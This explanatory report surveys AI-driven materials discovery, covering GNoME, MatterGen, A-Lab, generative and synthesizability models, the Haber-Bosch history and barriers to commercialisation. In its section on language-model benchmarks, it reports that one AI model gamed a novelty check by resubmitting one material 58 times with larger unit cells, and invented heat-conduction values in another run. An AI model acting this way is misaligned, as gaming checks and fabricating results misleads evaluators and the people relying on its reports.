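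Margins of this size are close to the network's error, so the DFT check matters. DFT also has errors. When Merchant and colleagues repeated the calculations with a more accurate form of DFT, 84% of the new two- and three-element crystals were still predicted to be stable.

A crystal also counts as stable only until someone finds a more stable competitor. GNoME found 2.2 million crystals that were stable compared with the materials in earlier databases, but many of them competed with each other. When the researchers redrew the hull to include them all, 381,000 new crystals remained on it. That is the fair number to quote, though news reports usually lead with the 2.2 million.

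### Why a stable crystal may not form

These searches calculate a crystal's energy at absolute zero (−273 °C), with every atom in a fixed place. Chemists make most such compounds in furnaces, often at around 1,000 °C. At a temperature T, atoms tend towards the arrangement with the lowest free energy

G = H − TS

where H is close to the energy that DFT estimates and S is the entropy, which is larger when the atoms have more possible arrangements. At absolute zero the entropy term vanishes, but in a furnace it can decide the outcome.

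If two metals in a crystal are very similar, they may share sites at random instead of occupying separate ones. In an equal mix, this adds k ln 2 of entropy per metal atom, where k is Boltzmann's constant (0.086 meV per kelvin). At 1,000 °C, this lowers the free energy by about 76 meV per metal atom. An ordered arrangement can be more stable at that temperature only if its energy is lower than the disordered one's by more than that amount, and for neighbouring rare-earth metals the difference is usually far smaller. A DFT search may therefore list an ordered crystal as new and stable, while synthesis produces a disordered one that chemists have known for decades.

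Chemists also need a way to make the compound. Schlesinger, Hjaltason and colleagues (2026), in *Thermodynamic assessment of machine learning models for solid-state synthesis prediction*, compare two oxides that are almost equally far above the hull, LaGaO₃ at 33 meV per atom and LaNb₃O₉ at 31. They score each recipe on how strongly its ingredients tend to form the target rather than by-products, and lower scores are better. The LaGaO₃ recipe scores 40, while the LaNb₃O₉ recipe scores 102 because its ingredients tend much more strongly to form another compound, LaNbO₄, than the target. Chemists have made both oxides, but a recipe like the one for LaNb₃O₉ is easier to get wrong.

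Of 2,495 published recipes for similar oxides, 92% scored below 100. Real materials also tend to lie on or near the hull. About half of the crystals in the main database of experimental structures are above it, but 90% of those are within 67 meV per atom of it.

Schlesinger and colleagues used these patterns to judge 2,673 new oxides from a generative AI model. About 60% were more than 100 meV above the hull, and about 60% of the other 1,057 had no recipe that scored below 100. That leaves roughly one in six that looks reasonably easy to make. Four machine-learning models that predict synthesizability predicted a higher share. The cut-offs are rough, since some known compounds fall outside them, but the models have a weakness that is hard to fix. Chemists rarely publish failed attempts, so training data drawn from published work include almost no compounds that somebody tried and failed to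 make.

### Objections to GNoME's crystals

The best evidence for GNoME is that 736 of its crystals match ones that experimenters made independently. The search started from databases as they stood in March 2021, and chemists kept adding new crystals while it ran. The matches show that the method can find real compounds, but they don't give a success rate, because nobody has tried to make most of the others.

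In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024), Cheetham and Seshadri, chemists with decades of experience making inorganic compounds, checked whether the predicted crystals were novel, credible and useful. They found "scant evidence" of any that were all three.

Many of GNoME's predicted crystals were not credible because they put similar metals on separate sites. In TbSmSeO₂, for example, terbium and samarium have the same charge and nearly the same size, so they would almost certainly mix. Separating the metals also makes a crystal less symmetrical, and this shows in GNoME's list. The four most common symmetry types there account for about a third of the crystals, and all four lack a centre of symmetry. Among the 24 most common types in the database of real crystals, only one lacks a centre, and it accounts for about 1% of structures. Another predicted compound, TbSmF₃₀,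 had whole fluorine molecules embedded in it.

To judge novelty, Cheetham and Seshadri picked ten crystals from the list at random. For each, they found a corresponding known structure, usually one with different elements and higher symmetry. About 11% of the listed crystals are less likely to be useful because they contain radioactive elements such as actinium, promethium or plutonium. Actinium is also scarce, with a tonne of uranium yielding less than a milligram.

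Ten crystals is a small sample, and a familiar structure with new elements can still be valuable. Cheetham and Seshadri themselves note that most breakthroughs have come from exploring known compounds, so a longer list of credible ones would be welcome. DeepMind stood by its claims, according to Silicon Republic (2024). The objection about disorder seems the most damaging, because it applies to a large part of the list and follows from how the calculation works.

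A later comparison suggests that the problem isn't unique to AI. Nguyen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery*, mapped 167,500 experimental crystals by similarity and found that they form clusters. When they drew the map using only crystals reported up to 2010, about 61% of the experimental crystals reported later fell inside an existing cluster, compared with 36% of a public sample from GNoME. The share was also 36% for theoretical crystals in the Materials Project, a public database of DFT results, and most of those crystals came from older methods.

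The GNoME sample had fairly ordinary ratios of atoms but very unusual combinations of elements, 96% of which were absent from experimental records since 1980. This helps explain how a crystal can count as new when checked against a database and still strike a chemist as a familiar structure with odd elements swapped in. The sample may not represent the full list, because DeepMind did not fully explain how it chose the 5,000 crystals.

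### Carbon-capture candidates

Even a stable, novel crystal needs a use. Meta and chemists at the Georgia Institute of Technology started with one, capturing carbon dioxide from air. They ran about 38 million DFT calculations to see how strongly carbon dioxide and water stick to metal–organic frameworks, which are porous crystals in which carbon-based molecules link metal atoms. They then picked out frameworks that looked promising.

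Berend Smit, a chemist at the Swiss institute EPFL, is sceptical of searches that rely mainly on data. Smit and Garcia's *The data-only illusion in materials discovery* (2026) argues that AI has transformed work with images and language, but that materials science has too little data, and synthesis is too complex, for the same approach to succeed. Smit and Garcia want researchers to combine AI with deep chemical insight.

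Carbon capture shows why that might matter. Only about 0.04% of air is carbon dioxide, while around 1% is often water vapour, or some 25 water molecules for each carbon dioxide molecule. A framework that binds both equally well mostly fills with water. It also has to release the carbon dioxide cheaply and survive thousands of cycles in damp air. Errors in the starting structures add to the difficulty. If a database entry lacks a hydrogen atom, the calculation may show a strong attraction that the real framework doesn't have. A chemist who knows the material might notice, but a model trained on the faulty result would learn the error.

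### Crystals designed to order

GNoME produces a long list of candidate crystals, which researchers search for ones with useful properties. A generative model aims to propose crystals with a chosen property directly. Microsoft's MatterGen uses diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. During training, software scrambles the elements, positions and unit cell of real crystals a little at a time until only noise is left, and a neural network learns to reverse each step. To generate a new crystal structure, the software starts from noise and applies the reversed steps. Further training on crystals with known properties steers the results towards a target property.

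In *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025) trained MatterGen on about 608,000 computed structures. They checked 1,024 of its crystals with DFT and found that 75% were stable by a generous definition, within 100 meV per atom of the hull, but only 3% were below the hull.

For a laboratory test, Zeni and colleagues chose bulk modulus, a measure of how strongly a material resists compression. They generated 8,192 candidates for each of four targets, narrowed these down to 75 and chose four to make. One attempt succeeded, producing TaCr₂O₆, an oxide of tantalum and chromium in which the two metals shared sites at random instead of following the predicted order. The target was 200 gigapascals. The highest of four measurements was 169, which the team described as within 20% of the target, and the average was 158, or 21% below it. The team preferred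 the highest reading because the sample was probably slightly porous.

The compound wasn't new either. Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, traced the same crystal structure, with equal amounts of tantalum and chromium, to papers from 1971 and 1972. The compound was in the reference data the Microsoft team used to check for novelty, and ordered versions of it were in the training data. The team had also assumed in their analysis that the atoms did not vibrate, which is physically impossible. When Juelsholt corrected this, the sample turned out to contain about 43% tantalum and 57% chromium, which is closer to the old compound than to the predicted one. The old compound is also stiffer, at 181 gigapascals.

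Whether MatterGen's prediction was new depends partly on the definition, since its exact proportions had never appeared in the literature. But tantalum and chromium can mix in almost any ratio in this structure, and by that standard each ratio would count as a new material. Juelsholt found few similar duplicates among MatterGen's other published examples, apart from some iron oxides that the Microsoft team had already flagged. The tantalum oxide may therefore have been an unlucky choice, but it was the material the team made to show that the method works.

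Older methods remain competitive with generative models. *Establishing baselines for generative discovery of inorganic crystals* (Szymanski and Bartel, 2025) found that swapping ions in known compounds was better than generative models at producing new stable materials, although many resembled known ones. Generative models were better at finding new structural frameworks, but they depend heavily on their training data. *Diffusion–Model–Driven Discovery of Ferroelectrics for Photocurrent Applications* reports that such models work well for oxides and nitrides, which are plentiful in the databases, but much less well for carbides and compounds rich in rare earths.

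Researchers have made some of the predicted materials and measured their properties. Zhao's (赵) *学者用AI预测超导材料，4种已合成并存在超导性* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an AI system called ElementsClaw that screened 2.4 million crystals and identified 68,000 possible superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance. Researchers made four of them and confirmed that they superconduct. None of them did so at more than 6.5 degrees above absolute zero, which is far too cold for power lines. Zhu and Xu's (朱 and 徐) *研究人员借助AI技术发现两种新型超导体* (2026) reports that a team including Finland's Aalto University also used AI to find two new superconductors and then made them.

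Heather Kulik, a chemical engineer at MIT, describes using AI to choose building blocks for polymers in the Latent Space podcast episode *Why There Is No "AlphaFold for Materials"*. Some of these building blocks break in an unexpected way under stress. Laboratory colleagues needed persuading to make the material, which proved four times tougher.

### How a robot laboratory chooses its next recipe

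Making so many candidates by hand would take far too long. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California built A-Lab, a self-driving laboratory for making inorganic powders, described in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023). Robots weigh and mix the ingredients, heat them in one of four furnaces and grind up the result. An instrument then fires X-rays at the powder, which scatters them in a pattern that depends on the crystals present. Machine-learning models use this pattern to estimate how much of the powder is the target material.

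Self-driving laboratories can choose the next experiment in several ways, which Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) review in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*. A common one is Bayesian optimisation, in which a model predicts the result of each possible experiment and how uncertain that prediction is. A simple rule is to run the experiment with the highest score, where

score = predicted result + κ × uncertainty

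and κ sets how much the laboratory favours the unknown. Suppose the model predicts a yield of 60% at 800 °C, give or take 2 points, and 50% at 950 °C, give or take 15. With κ = 1 the scores are 62 and 65, so the laboratory tries 950 °C. The prediction there is lower, but the chance of a pleasant surprise is greater.

A-Lab first tries up to five recipes for each target, which a model generates by analogy with published recipes for similar materials. If none gives a product that is more than half target material, another program designs new recipes on the assumption that solids react two at a time. These recipes are chosen to avoid stable intermediate compounds that have little tendency to react further.

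The early recipes for the target, CaFe₂P₂O₉, produced iron phosphate and calcium phosphate. Turning these into the target would release only 8 meV per atom, so the reaction tended to stall. The program found ingredients that formed a different intermediate, CaFe₃P₃O₁₃, which releases 77 meV per atom when it reacts with calcium oxide to give the target. The yield rose by about 70%.

The program also records every reaction between two solids, and it had recorded 88 by the end. If a new recipe leads to the same intermediates as an earlier one, the laboratory does not need to test it at higher temperatures. This reduced the number of recipes to consider by up to 80% compared with trying them all. No competent chemist would try them all, so the reduction does not measure how much faster A-Lab is than a person.

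Most of the compounds that A-Lab made came from the recipes it had imitated. The planning program improved the yield for nine targets, including six for which the first recipes had produced none of the target.

### What A-Lab made

In November 2023, the team reported that A-Lab had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted over 17 days. Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and colleagues examined the data and concluded that A-Lab had probably discovered nothing new (Chemistry World, 2024).

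One of their criticisms was about disorder. Palgrave thought two-thirds of the targets were just ordered versions of compounds that chemists already knew in disordered form. Their other criticism was that the software had interpreted the X-ray patterns badly, and Palgrave compared its work to that of a complete novice. An ordered crystal and its disordered version often have almost the same pattern, and many of A-Lab's products had patterns identical to one another, so the software could easily report a target that wasn't there.

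Gerbrand Ceder, one of the leaders of A-Lab, replied with further data and insisted that the compounds were real. He accepted that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim was to show what the laboratory could do on its own.

In 2026, Nature published an *Author Correction* by Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues. The team had removed one compound because it was in the software's training data, which left 40 reported successes out of 57 targets. They then reanalysed the patterns by hand, confirming 36 of the 40 and judging four inconclusive, and reviewers checked this analysis. The team also wrote that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform and "not necessarily new to science".

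The correction largely answers the doubts about whether A-Lab made its targets, although many samples still contained a good deal of other material and the team counted a partly disordered product as a success. The correction also withdraws the original claim of novelty. An automated check in *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance help navigate in the materials space* gives further evidence against novelty. It found close matches among known crystals for all 43 A-Lab products it examined, including partial successes.

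A-Lab is still an achievement. It tested 353 recipes in 17 days and made 36 compounds for which its software's training data contained no recipe. Such a lab would be very useful to a chemist with a list of promising compounds to make, but its results are weak evidence that AI can supply that list.

Only 30% of the recipes worked. Within the narrow range of stability the team tested, a target's stability was not clearly related to whether A-Lab could make it. A-Lab failed to make 17 targets, 11 of them because a reaction was too slow. When people reground some of these samples and heated them to higher temperatures, they obtained two more of the targets.

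### Seven targets out of sixteen

Predicting directly whether chemists could make a crystal might work better than relying on its stability. *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (Prein, O'Leary and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that researchers at Altrove, a French materials company, and the Technical University of Munich trained to do this. One part of the model processes the chemical formula and another processes the crystal structure. The researchers applied it to crystals from GNoME and two other databases.

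| Step | Number left |
| --- | --- |
| Computed crystals in the three databases | 4.4 million |
| Crystals the model rated as possible to make | 1.3 million |
| Very high scores, without platinum-group metals | about 15,000 |
| Non-toxic oxides | about 500 |
| Realistic and apparently unmade, after checks by a language model and experts | 80 |
| Targets with similar enough recipes to share a furnace | 24 |
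| Samples the team could analyse | 16 |
| Samples containing the target | 7 |

The laboratory work took three days. Eight of the 24 samples stuck to their crucibles, so the team couldn't analyse them. Prein and colleagues report a success rate of 44%, or seven of the 16 samples analysed. The rate falls to 29% if all 24 attempts are counted. This difference supports Xu and colleagues' recommendation to report attempted experiments, valid experiments and confirmed claims separately.

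Both parts of the model seem necessary. In an earlier trial, the researchers chose nine candidates by formula alone and made none of them. The formula-only version often favoured unrealistic forms of well-known compounds, and a structure-only version favoured impossible chemistry, such as AsH₄F₇.

Novelty was again a problem. The team made nine compounds, counting two samples that had the right composition but a different structure. Three were nearly identical to materials already in the databases, and three more had similar structures on record that the Materials Project had wrongly marked as theoretical. Of the remaining three, one made up only 3.3% of its sample. Another, Nd₃BTeO₉, came from GNoME's list and was almost pure, but other chemists had described making it in 2023. The third did not have the structure the team had aimed for.

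Prein and colleagues acknowledge this, and it results partly from their method. A model trained on compounds chemists have already made will give its highest scores to similar crystals. Choosing lower-scoring candidates would probably produce more new materials and more failures.

### Recipes from language models

General-purpose language models can now run this kind of search. Discovered Materials, a company that develops materials for computer chips, tested seven of them in August 2026 with its *Material Discovery Bench*. The task was to find electrical insulators that conduct heat well, which would help to cool stacked chips. A candidate had to meet targets for heat conduction, electrical behaviour and stiffness. It also had to be dynamically stable, meaning that small movements of its atoms don't make the crystal collapse. This is a weaker requirement than being more stable than every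 competing compound.

The models found over 500 such materials between them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best, averaging four per run. Each model also had to write a recipe for making its material as a thin film. Another language model graded the recipes using criteria written by experts, who also checked the grading. Only one recipe was plausible enough that a reviewer wanted to try it, and the company has begun trying to make that material. Even among GPT-5.6 Sol's recipes, 81% had critical flaws, compared with 96% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

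Some of the models also cheated. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 submitted one material 58 times in a single run, each time describing it with a larger unit cell so that the novelty check would miss the repetition. This exploited the same kind of weakness that had misled MatterGen's novelty check, since one crystal can be described in many ways. In another run, Claude Fable 5 made up values for heat conduction.

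A-Lab's recipes worked 30% of the time, but this isn't a fair comparison because A-Lab was making oxides and phosphates that are stable in air, and thousands of similar recipes have been published. Thin films of unusual compounds have far fewer precedents. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models that are not on the leaderboard, so the result could soon be out of date. A recipe that looks good on paper would still need to work in an experiment.

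### Data, synthesis or theory

Researchers disagree about what holds the field back most. Merchant and colleagues found that GNoME's errors fell steadily as they added data, and researchers can always generate more with DFT. This suggests that larger datasets could bring large improvements in materials science, as they have for language models.

Kulik agrees that data are the problem but doubts that more DFT results would solve it, because DFT only approximates reality. Standard DFT, for example, wrongly predicts that germanium, a semiconductor, behaves electrically like a metal. Accurate measurements exist mainly for what Kulik calls "really boring chemistry", and published papers sometimes give values that don't match their own graphs. Kulik also explains why the field has no equivalent of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. Proteins are built from 20 amino acids,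 so a model can plausibly learn how they all behave. In materials, each element has its own chemistry, and little of what a model learns about one element applies to another.

Lambard (2026), in *Beyond Structure*, considers synthesis the main obstacle and wants AI to start by designing recipes instead of crystals, with structure and properties following from the recipe. As evidence, Lambard says that chemists have made fewer than 2% of over 50,000 low-energy compounds found in large computer searches. But that figure includes compounds that nobody has tried to make, so it is weak evidence of how hard synthesis is.

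A-Lab's failures are better evidence. The team attributed 13 of the 17 to experimental problems such as slow reactions, and only three to errors in the calculations. One of those three was La₅Mn₅O₁₆. Every attempt to make it produced LaMnO₃, which chemists make routinely but which DFT wrongly calculates to be 120 meV per atom above the hull. A model trained on more DFT results of the same kind would reproduce this error.

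Those numbers support Lambard's view, but only if disordered products count as successes. If Palgrave is right that two-thirds of the targets were really known disordered compounds, the calculations were wrong about far more than three of them. Theory would then be the bigger problem, which is closer to Smit and Garcia's view. Synthesis is probably the main obstacle for a chemist who already has a worthwhile target, but the treatment of disorder is the main obstacle for anyone hoping to find new materials in a list like GNoME's.

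The calls for more data and for better synthesis are easier to reconcile, because the scarcest data are records of failed syntheses. At A-Lab's pace, a laboratory could test 2,495 recipes in four months, as many as the published recipes Schlesinger and colleagues used, and it would also record the failures. Several companies, including Lila Sciences and Periodic Labs, are betting on automated experiments. Liam Fedus, a co-founder of Periodic Labs who helped create ChatGPT, argued in October 2026 that AI should move on from mathematics to the laboratory, according to the Chinese outlet 机器之心 (*ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了*, 2026).

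Lambard warns that identifying what an experiment has produced is often the slowest and most manual part of the process. A-Lab's software went wrong at this step, and the laboratory may have mislabelled four of its 40 reported successes. At that error rate, running more experiments would give the next model more mislabelled examples to learn from.

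## From a laboratory sample to a product on the market

A compound made in a laboratory must be produced at scale and find buyers before it can add to anyone's supply of food, water or energy. The best-documented materials that AI has helped to design are still laboratory samples, pilots or products on trial with customers. The catalyst used to make nitrogen fertiliser has reached large-scale commercial use, and its history gives some idea of how much work remains for the AI-assisted materials and how much one material can achieve.

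### How ammonia got from the bench to the factory

Crops need nitrogen, but most cannot use the nitrogen gas in the air, because a very strong bond holds its two atoms together. In 1908 the German chemist Fritz Haber approached the chemical company BASF with a way to turn it into ammonia, which can be made into fertiliser:

N₂ + 3H₂ ⇌ 2NH₃

The reaction turns four molecules of gas into two, so high pressure favours ammonia. Heat speeds up the reaction but also breaks ammonia down, so chemists want a catalyst that works at the lowest possible temperature. The best catalysts Haber found were osmium and uranium. According to Flavell-While's *Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch*, the process Haber patented a year later gave about 15% ammonia at 175 atmospheres and 550 °C.

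BASF asked the engineer Carl Bosch to turn this into an industry. His Nobel lecture, *The development of the chemical high pressure method* (Bosch, 1932), lists three problems the team worked on at the same time: obtaining cheap hydrogen and nitrogen, finding a durable catalyst, and building equipment that could withstand the reaction.

The world's supply of osmium was a few kilograms, and BASF had already bought it. Traces of oxygen or water ruined uranium. The team ran 24 small reactors day and night for years and carried out 20,000 tests. They found that iron mixed with small amounts of other substances was cheap, stable and fast enough. Factories still use catalysts of this kind.

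Machine learning might well have shortened that search, but it was the steel reactors that held the project up. BASF's patent on the mixed catalysts dates from January 1910. Later that year, the team filled two steel tubes with the new catalyst for the first production trial, and both burst after 80 hours, although their walls were three centimetres thick. Bosch at first suspected nitrogen, because the literature described a brittle compound of nitrogen and iron. Examination under a microscope showed that hydrogen had entered the steel and reacted with the carbon that made it strong. In 1911 the team solved this with a thin lining of soft steel inside a strong outer jacket. Hydrogen seeped through the lining and escaped through small holes in the jacket before it could do any damage.

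The jackets still buckled, and some exploded, until the team learned to heat the reactor from inside. Having the iron catalyst from the first day would not have kept Bosch's tubes from bursting. The first compressors ran for half a day at most, and engineers spent years getting them to run for six months. BASF dates the opening of the first plant, at Oppau, to 9 September 1913, more than three and a half years after the catalyst patent.

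Haber's proposal became a working plant in only five years. Bosch's company could pay hundreds of scientists, and the First World War later cut Germany off from imports, which gave the company a strong reason to perfect the process. It also had coal for making hydrogen, which was the largest cost. Turning the finished gas mixture into ammonia added little to the cost. Today, cheaper hydrogen would probably lower the price of fertiliser more than a better catalyst found with AI would, unless that catalyst worked at pressures low enough for small, cheap plants near farms.

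Most estimates of the share of humanity fed by the process fall between 40% and 50%, or around four billion people, according to Our World in Data's *How many people does synthetic fertilizer feed?* (2017). The data series *World population fed by synthetic nitrogen fertilizers* (2026) puts the share at 44% in 2000 and 48% in 2008, and assumes no change since. Flavell-While's estimate is lower, since it suggests that the world could still grow about two-thirds as much food without the process.

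Nobody can directly measure how much of the world's food depends on synthetic fertiliser. Better varieties, irrigation and machinery also raised harvests over the same period, and rich countries feed much of their grain to animals, so part of the loss without fertiliser would be in meat production. But even if the share is only a third, that is enough food for over 2.5 billion people. No other material in this field has a comparable record, and most of the gain came decades after the first factory opened, as farmers adopted fertiliser and crop varieties that could make use of it.

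### What stops most new materials

A larger reactor can behave differently from a small one. A vessel ten times as wide, long and high holds 1,000 times as much material but has only 100 times as much surface, so each litre has a tenth of the surface to lose heat through. Bosch's small test reactors stayed strong because the air around them cooled their outer walls. A mixture that stays at a steady temperature in a flask may overheat in a tank and produce a different substance.

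Impurities also become harder to avoid. A chemist can buy very pure ingredients for a few grams of product, but a factory has to use what it can afford by the truckload. Carbon monoxide and sulphur poison the iron catalyst for ammonia, and Bosch's team had to build its own instruments to detect oxygen at 0.01%. The newsletter essay *Material discovery is accelerating, but experiments’ reproducibility is not* describes a similar problem with the metal–organic frameworks that researchers are testing for carbon capture. Results varied between laboratories, largely because their ingredients came from different suppliers.

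Then the new material has to compete with one that is already in production. Suppose it would cost 10% less than its rival today but needs ten years to reach the market, and the rival gets 5% cheaper every year. By then the rival's price will have fallen by about 40%, and the new material will be about 50% more expensive unless its own costs have also fallen. The rival also has factories in place. The National Academies' *Materials Development and Commercialization Process*, an American review of how industries adopt materials, lists existing investment and room to improve current technology among the usual reasons for delay.

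Computer chips are one of its examples. Engineers knew for over 30 years that chips would run faster with copper wiring than with aluminium, because copper has about 40% less electrical resistance. But copper spreads into silicon and stops the transistors working. IBM found a reliable barrier in 1986 and made chips with copper wiring on a production line in 1989. The industry's change to a different type of transistor then took priority, and IBM did not announce its copper chips until 1997.

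Some properties take years to test. A solar panel has to last about 25 years outdoors, so manufacturers use heat to age it faster in tests. As a rough rule, many chemical reactions double in speed with every 10 °C rise in temperature. At 85 °C, a panel would then age 16 times as fast as at 45 °C, so 25 years of ageing would take about 19 months. This works only if the panel fails in the same way at both temperatures. A new material may also degrade slowly in a way that nobody has thought to test for. Twenty years after the first burst tubes, Bosch's company was still finding that hydrogen attacked steel at temperatures and in places that engineers had not expected.

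Customers know this, which is partly why battery makers ask for the long series of samples described earlier. The National Academies add that an engineer gets only a modest reward for approving a slightly better material, but may destroy an aircraft by approving one that fails. By the end of the 1960s, the engine maker Pratt & Whitney had turbine blades that were each a single crystal of metal, which can run hotter than ordinary blades and so save fuel. But some blades of a related, earlier type failed a military test, and the company spent five years on the remaining problems. It put single-crystal blades on the market in 1982.

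A new chemical may also need safety clearance. Under the European Union's REACH rules, a company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it and supply data on its hazards. Larger quantities require more data, which from 100 tonnes a year can include long animal studies that the company must propose to the authorities before starting. In the United States, a company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency at least 90 days before starting commercial production of a chemical that is not on the national inventory, then wait for the agency's decision, which often takes longer. Both systems have looser rules for research, so the delay tends to come just as a company wants to expand.

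The registration requirement affects some materials much more than others. A new molecule for a cooling fluid has to be registered, but a new alloy often doesn't, because European law treats it as a mixture of metals, and other companies have usually registered those metals already. Safety rules can also help a new material by restricting the product it is meant to replace.

### How long it usually takes

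New materials are often said to take about 20 years to get from discovery to use, but the evidence for that figure is thin. The National Academies' *Frontiers of Materials Research* (2019) calls it typical for many industries. In *Faster*, the materials scientist Alexander King traces it to a magazine article that listed nine materials with gaps of 20 years. A list of slow cases can't show how long materials normally take, and it leaves out those that never reached the market.

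Some materials have reached the market much faster. The neodymium magnet, now the standard strong magnet in electric motors, went from discovery in 1984 to production by 1986. Manufacturers already wanted a replacement for samarium–cobalt magnets, whose ingredients had become hard to get. Lead-free solder took 12 years from its invention in 1994 to worldwide use, helped by laws against lead. A material can evidently reach the market quickly if it fits an existing product and factory, but not if it needs a new product built around it.

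A new material also takes time to replace an old one after it reaches the market. The older National Academies report found that this typically takes 10 to 25 years, measured from when the new material has a tenth of the market to when it has nine-tenths. Synthetic rubber took nearly 60 years, and detergent took under nine to replace soap in America.

In 2011 the US government set out to make the whole process of bringing a new material to market at least twice as fast. *Quantitative Benchmark for Time to Market (QBTM) for New Materials Innovation* (2016), from the government's standards institute, NIST, pointed out that nobody had a consistent way to measure how long that process took. This makes it hard to check companies' claims that they have cut a decade of work to a few months. Usually they are comparing the time they spent on design alone with the time someone else took to get from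 the laboratory to the market.

### How far AI-assisted materials have got

Several kinds of material could add to basic resources, and each has a strong competitor.

| Material | What it could provide | What it has to beat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ammonia catalyst | Cheaper fertiliser | Cheap iron catalysts that can last over a decade |
| Desalination membrane | Fresh water for less energy | Membranes in plants that already use only about three times the minimum energy |
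| Battery material | Storage for wind and solar power | Lithium cells that keep getting cheaper |
| Solar cell material | More electricity from the same area | Silicon panels that last 25 years or more |
| Magnet without rare earths | Motors and wind turbines that don't depend on a few mines | Neodymium magnets |
| Sorbent | Carbon dioxide captured from air or exhaust gas | Established liquids and solids, and the option of not capturing it |

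*Accelerating computational materials discovery with artificial intelligence and cloud high-performance computing* (2024) describes a search by Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory for a solid electrolyte, the part of a battery that carries charge between the electrodes. They screened more than 32 million candidates, picked out 18 and made the most promising, a family of chlorides containing sodium, lithium and yttrium. They then confirmed the structure and measured the conductivity of the samples. The material was therefore at the laboratory stage, before the A-samples that carmakers begin with.

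A British company, Materials Nexus, used AI to design a magnet called MagNex that contains no rare earths. *AI helps quickly develop rare earth-free permanent magnet*, a report on the mining news site Mining.com, repeats the company's claims that the work took three months and that the magnet's materials cost 20% as much as those of rare-earth magnets. The cost comparison means little without a figure for the magnet's strength. Ordinary ferrite magnets, the kind on refrigerator doors, are also cheap and free of rare earths, but neodymium magnets can store about ten times as much magnetic energy in the same volume. If MagNex stored a fifth as much as neodymium, a motor would need roughly five times as much of it, which would cancel the saving.

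The University of Sheffield's *Collaboration rapidly develops rare-earth-free materials* confirms that people made and measured alloys the software had suggested. Over a year, the company sent a new shortlist every three months, and the laboratory's results went back into the model. The project ended with a 3D-printed miniature demonstration, and the partners planned to scale up the best alloy. Sheffield was a project partner, so this isn't an independent test, and its account gives no figures for the magnet's performance.

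Niron Magnetics, an American company, is further along with a magnet made of iron nitride, a compound whose unusual magnetism physicists first reported in 1972. It has opened a pilot plant and expected to have a factory making 1,500 tons a year running in 2026, which would be under 1% of world neodymium magnet output. S&P Global's *CES 2026* reports that motors using Niron's magnets were at the prototype stage in January 2026. The company doesn't present the material as an AI discovery, and its lead comes from years spent learning to manufacture a known compound.

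The start-up Orbital Materials, which has also worked on a coolant, has developed a sorbent that captures carbon dioxide using waste heat from data centres. Reuters' *Amazon to pilot AI-designed material for carbon removal* (2024) reported Amazon's plan to try it, and Semafor's *Data center in UK becomes proving ground for new carbon capture technology* reported a pilot with the British firm Civo. Orbital Materials announced that AI had improved the sorbent's performance tenfold, but this compares it with the company's earlier versions. A buyer would want to know the cost per tonne of carbon dioxide and how long the sorbent lasts.

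In *The Future of Data Center Technology*, Orbital Materials expected a first test at a data centre at the end of 2025. By May 2026 the company had renamed itself Orbital Industries, and Kahn (2026), in *Orbital Industries, startup using AI to discover exotic new materials*, described its first two products as a cooling system and a prefabricated data centre, rather than the sorbent.

The coolant has gone furthest toward the market. Orbital's software screened hundreds of thousands of molecules for one that could cool computer chips without "forever chemicals", which regulators are restricting. The company made a family of these coolants, found a manufacturer and began qualification with large chip suppliers. It plans to start selling the fluid in 2027. Its chief executive, Jonathan Godwin, told Kahn that such a fluid would normally take ten years and $100 million to develop, and that Orbital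 had developed its own in months. That time doesn't include qualification, which was still under way.

Godwin also said that it would be the first AI-designed molecule on the market in any industry. He has an interest in overlooking rivals, and the claim depends on what counts as AI-designed. Still, even someone selling this technology thought no such molecule had reached the market by the middle of 2026. The first customers would be data centres, which have plenty of money and an urgent problem with heat. The molecule could later spread beyond this rich niche, as lithium-ion batteries spread beyond portable electronics.

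### The study that MIT disowned

For a few months, there seemed to be excellent evidence that AI makes materials companies more inventive. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) described an experiment in which a large, unnamed American company supposedly gave an AI tool to 1,018 scientists in a random order. Scientists with the tool reportedly discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more prototypes.

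Toner-Rodgers was a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Two of MIT's best-known economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised the paper. The European Central Bank and the research service of the US Congress cited it, according to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*.

In January 2025 a computer scientist, Charles Elkan, wrote to the two professors with doubts. According to Dugan and Lahart's *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*, Elkan thought the tool sounded too good to have existed when the company supposedly introduced it, and wondered why the company would keep quiet about it. Later that month, the glassmaker Corning complained to a United Nations agency that someone had registered the web address corningresearch.com. The agency found that Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered it.

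MIT investigated and, on 16 May 2025, announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and that the author was no longer at the university. Acemoglu and Autor asked people to stop relying on the findings. Toner-Rodgers told fellow students that the data were real and that only the agreement to use them was forged. But Corning and 3M, two of the few American companies large enough to fit the description, told Dugan and Lahart that they had neither run the experiment nor shared any data.

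A materials scientist might have caught it sooner. BS Detector's blog post *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, written by a materials scientist, points out that the paper used a single scale to measure the novelty of metals, polymers and other materials, although new alloys differ from old alloys in a different way than new polymers differ from old polymers. The post also calls the results suspiciously clean, with a clear effect on everything the paper measured.

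Without that paper, the remaining evidence is about other topics. *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (2026) reviews studies of companies in general and reports mixed results. In France, companies that use AI are more productive, but mostly because companies that were already productive adopted it. Companies that developed their own AI were an exception, which is mildly encouraging for firms like Orbital.

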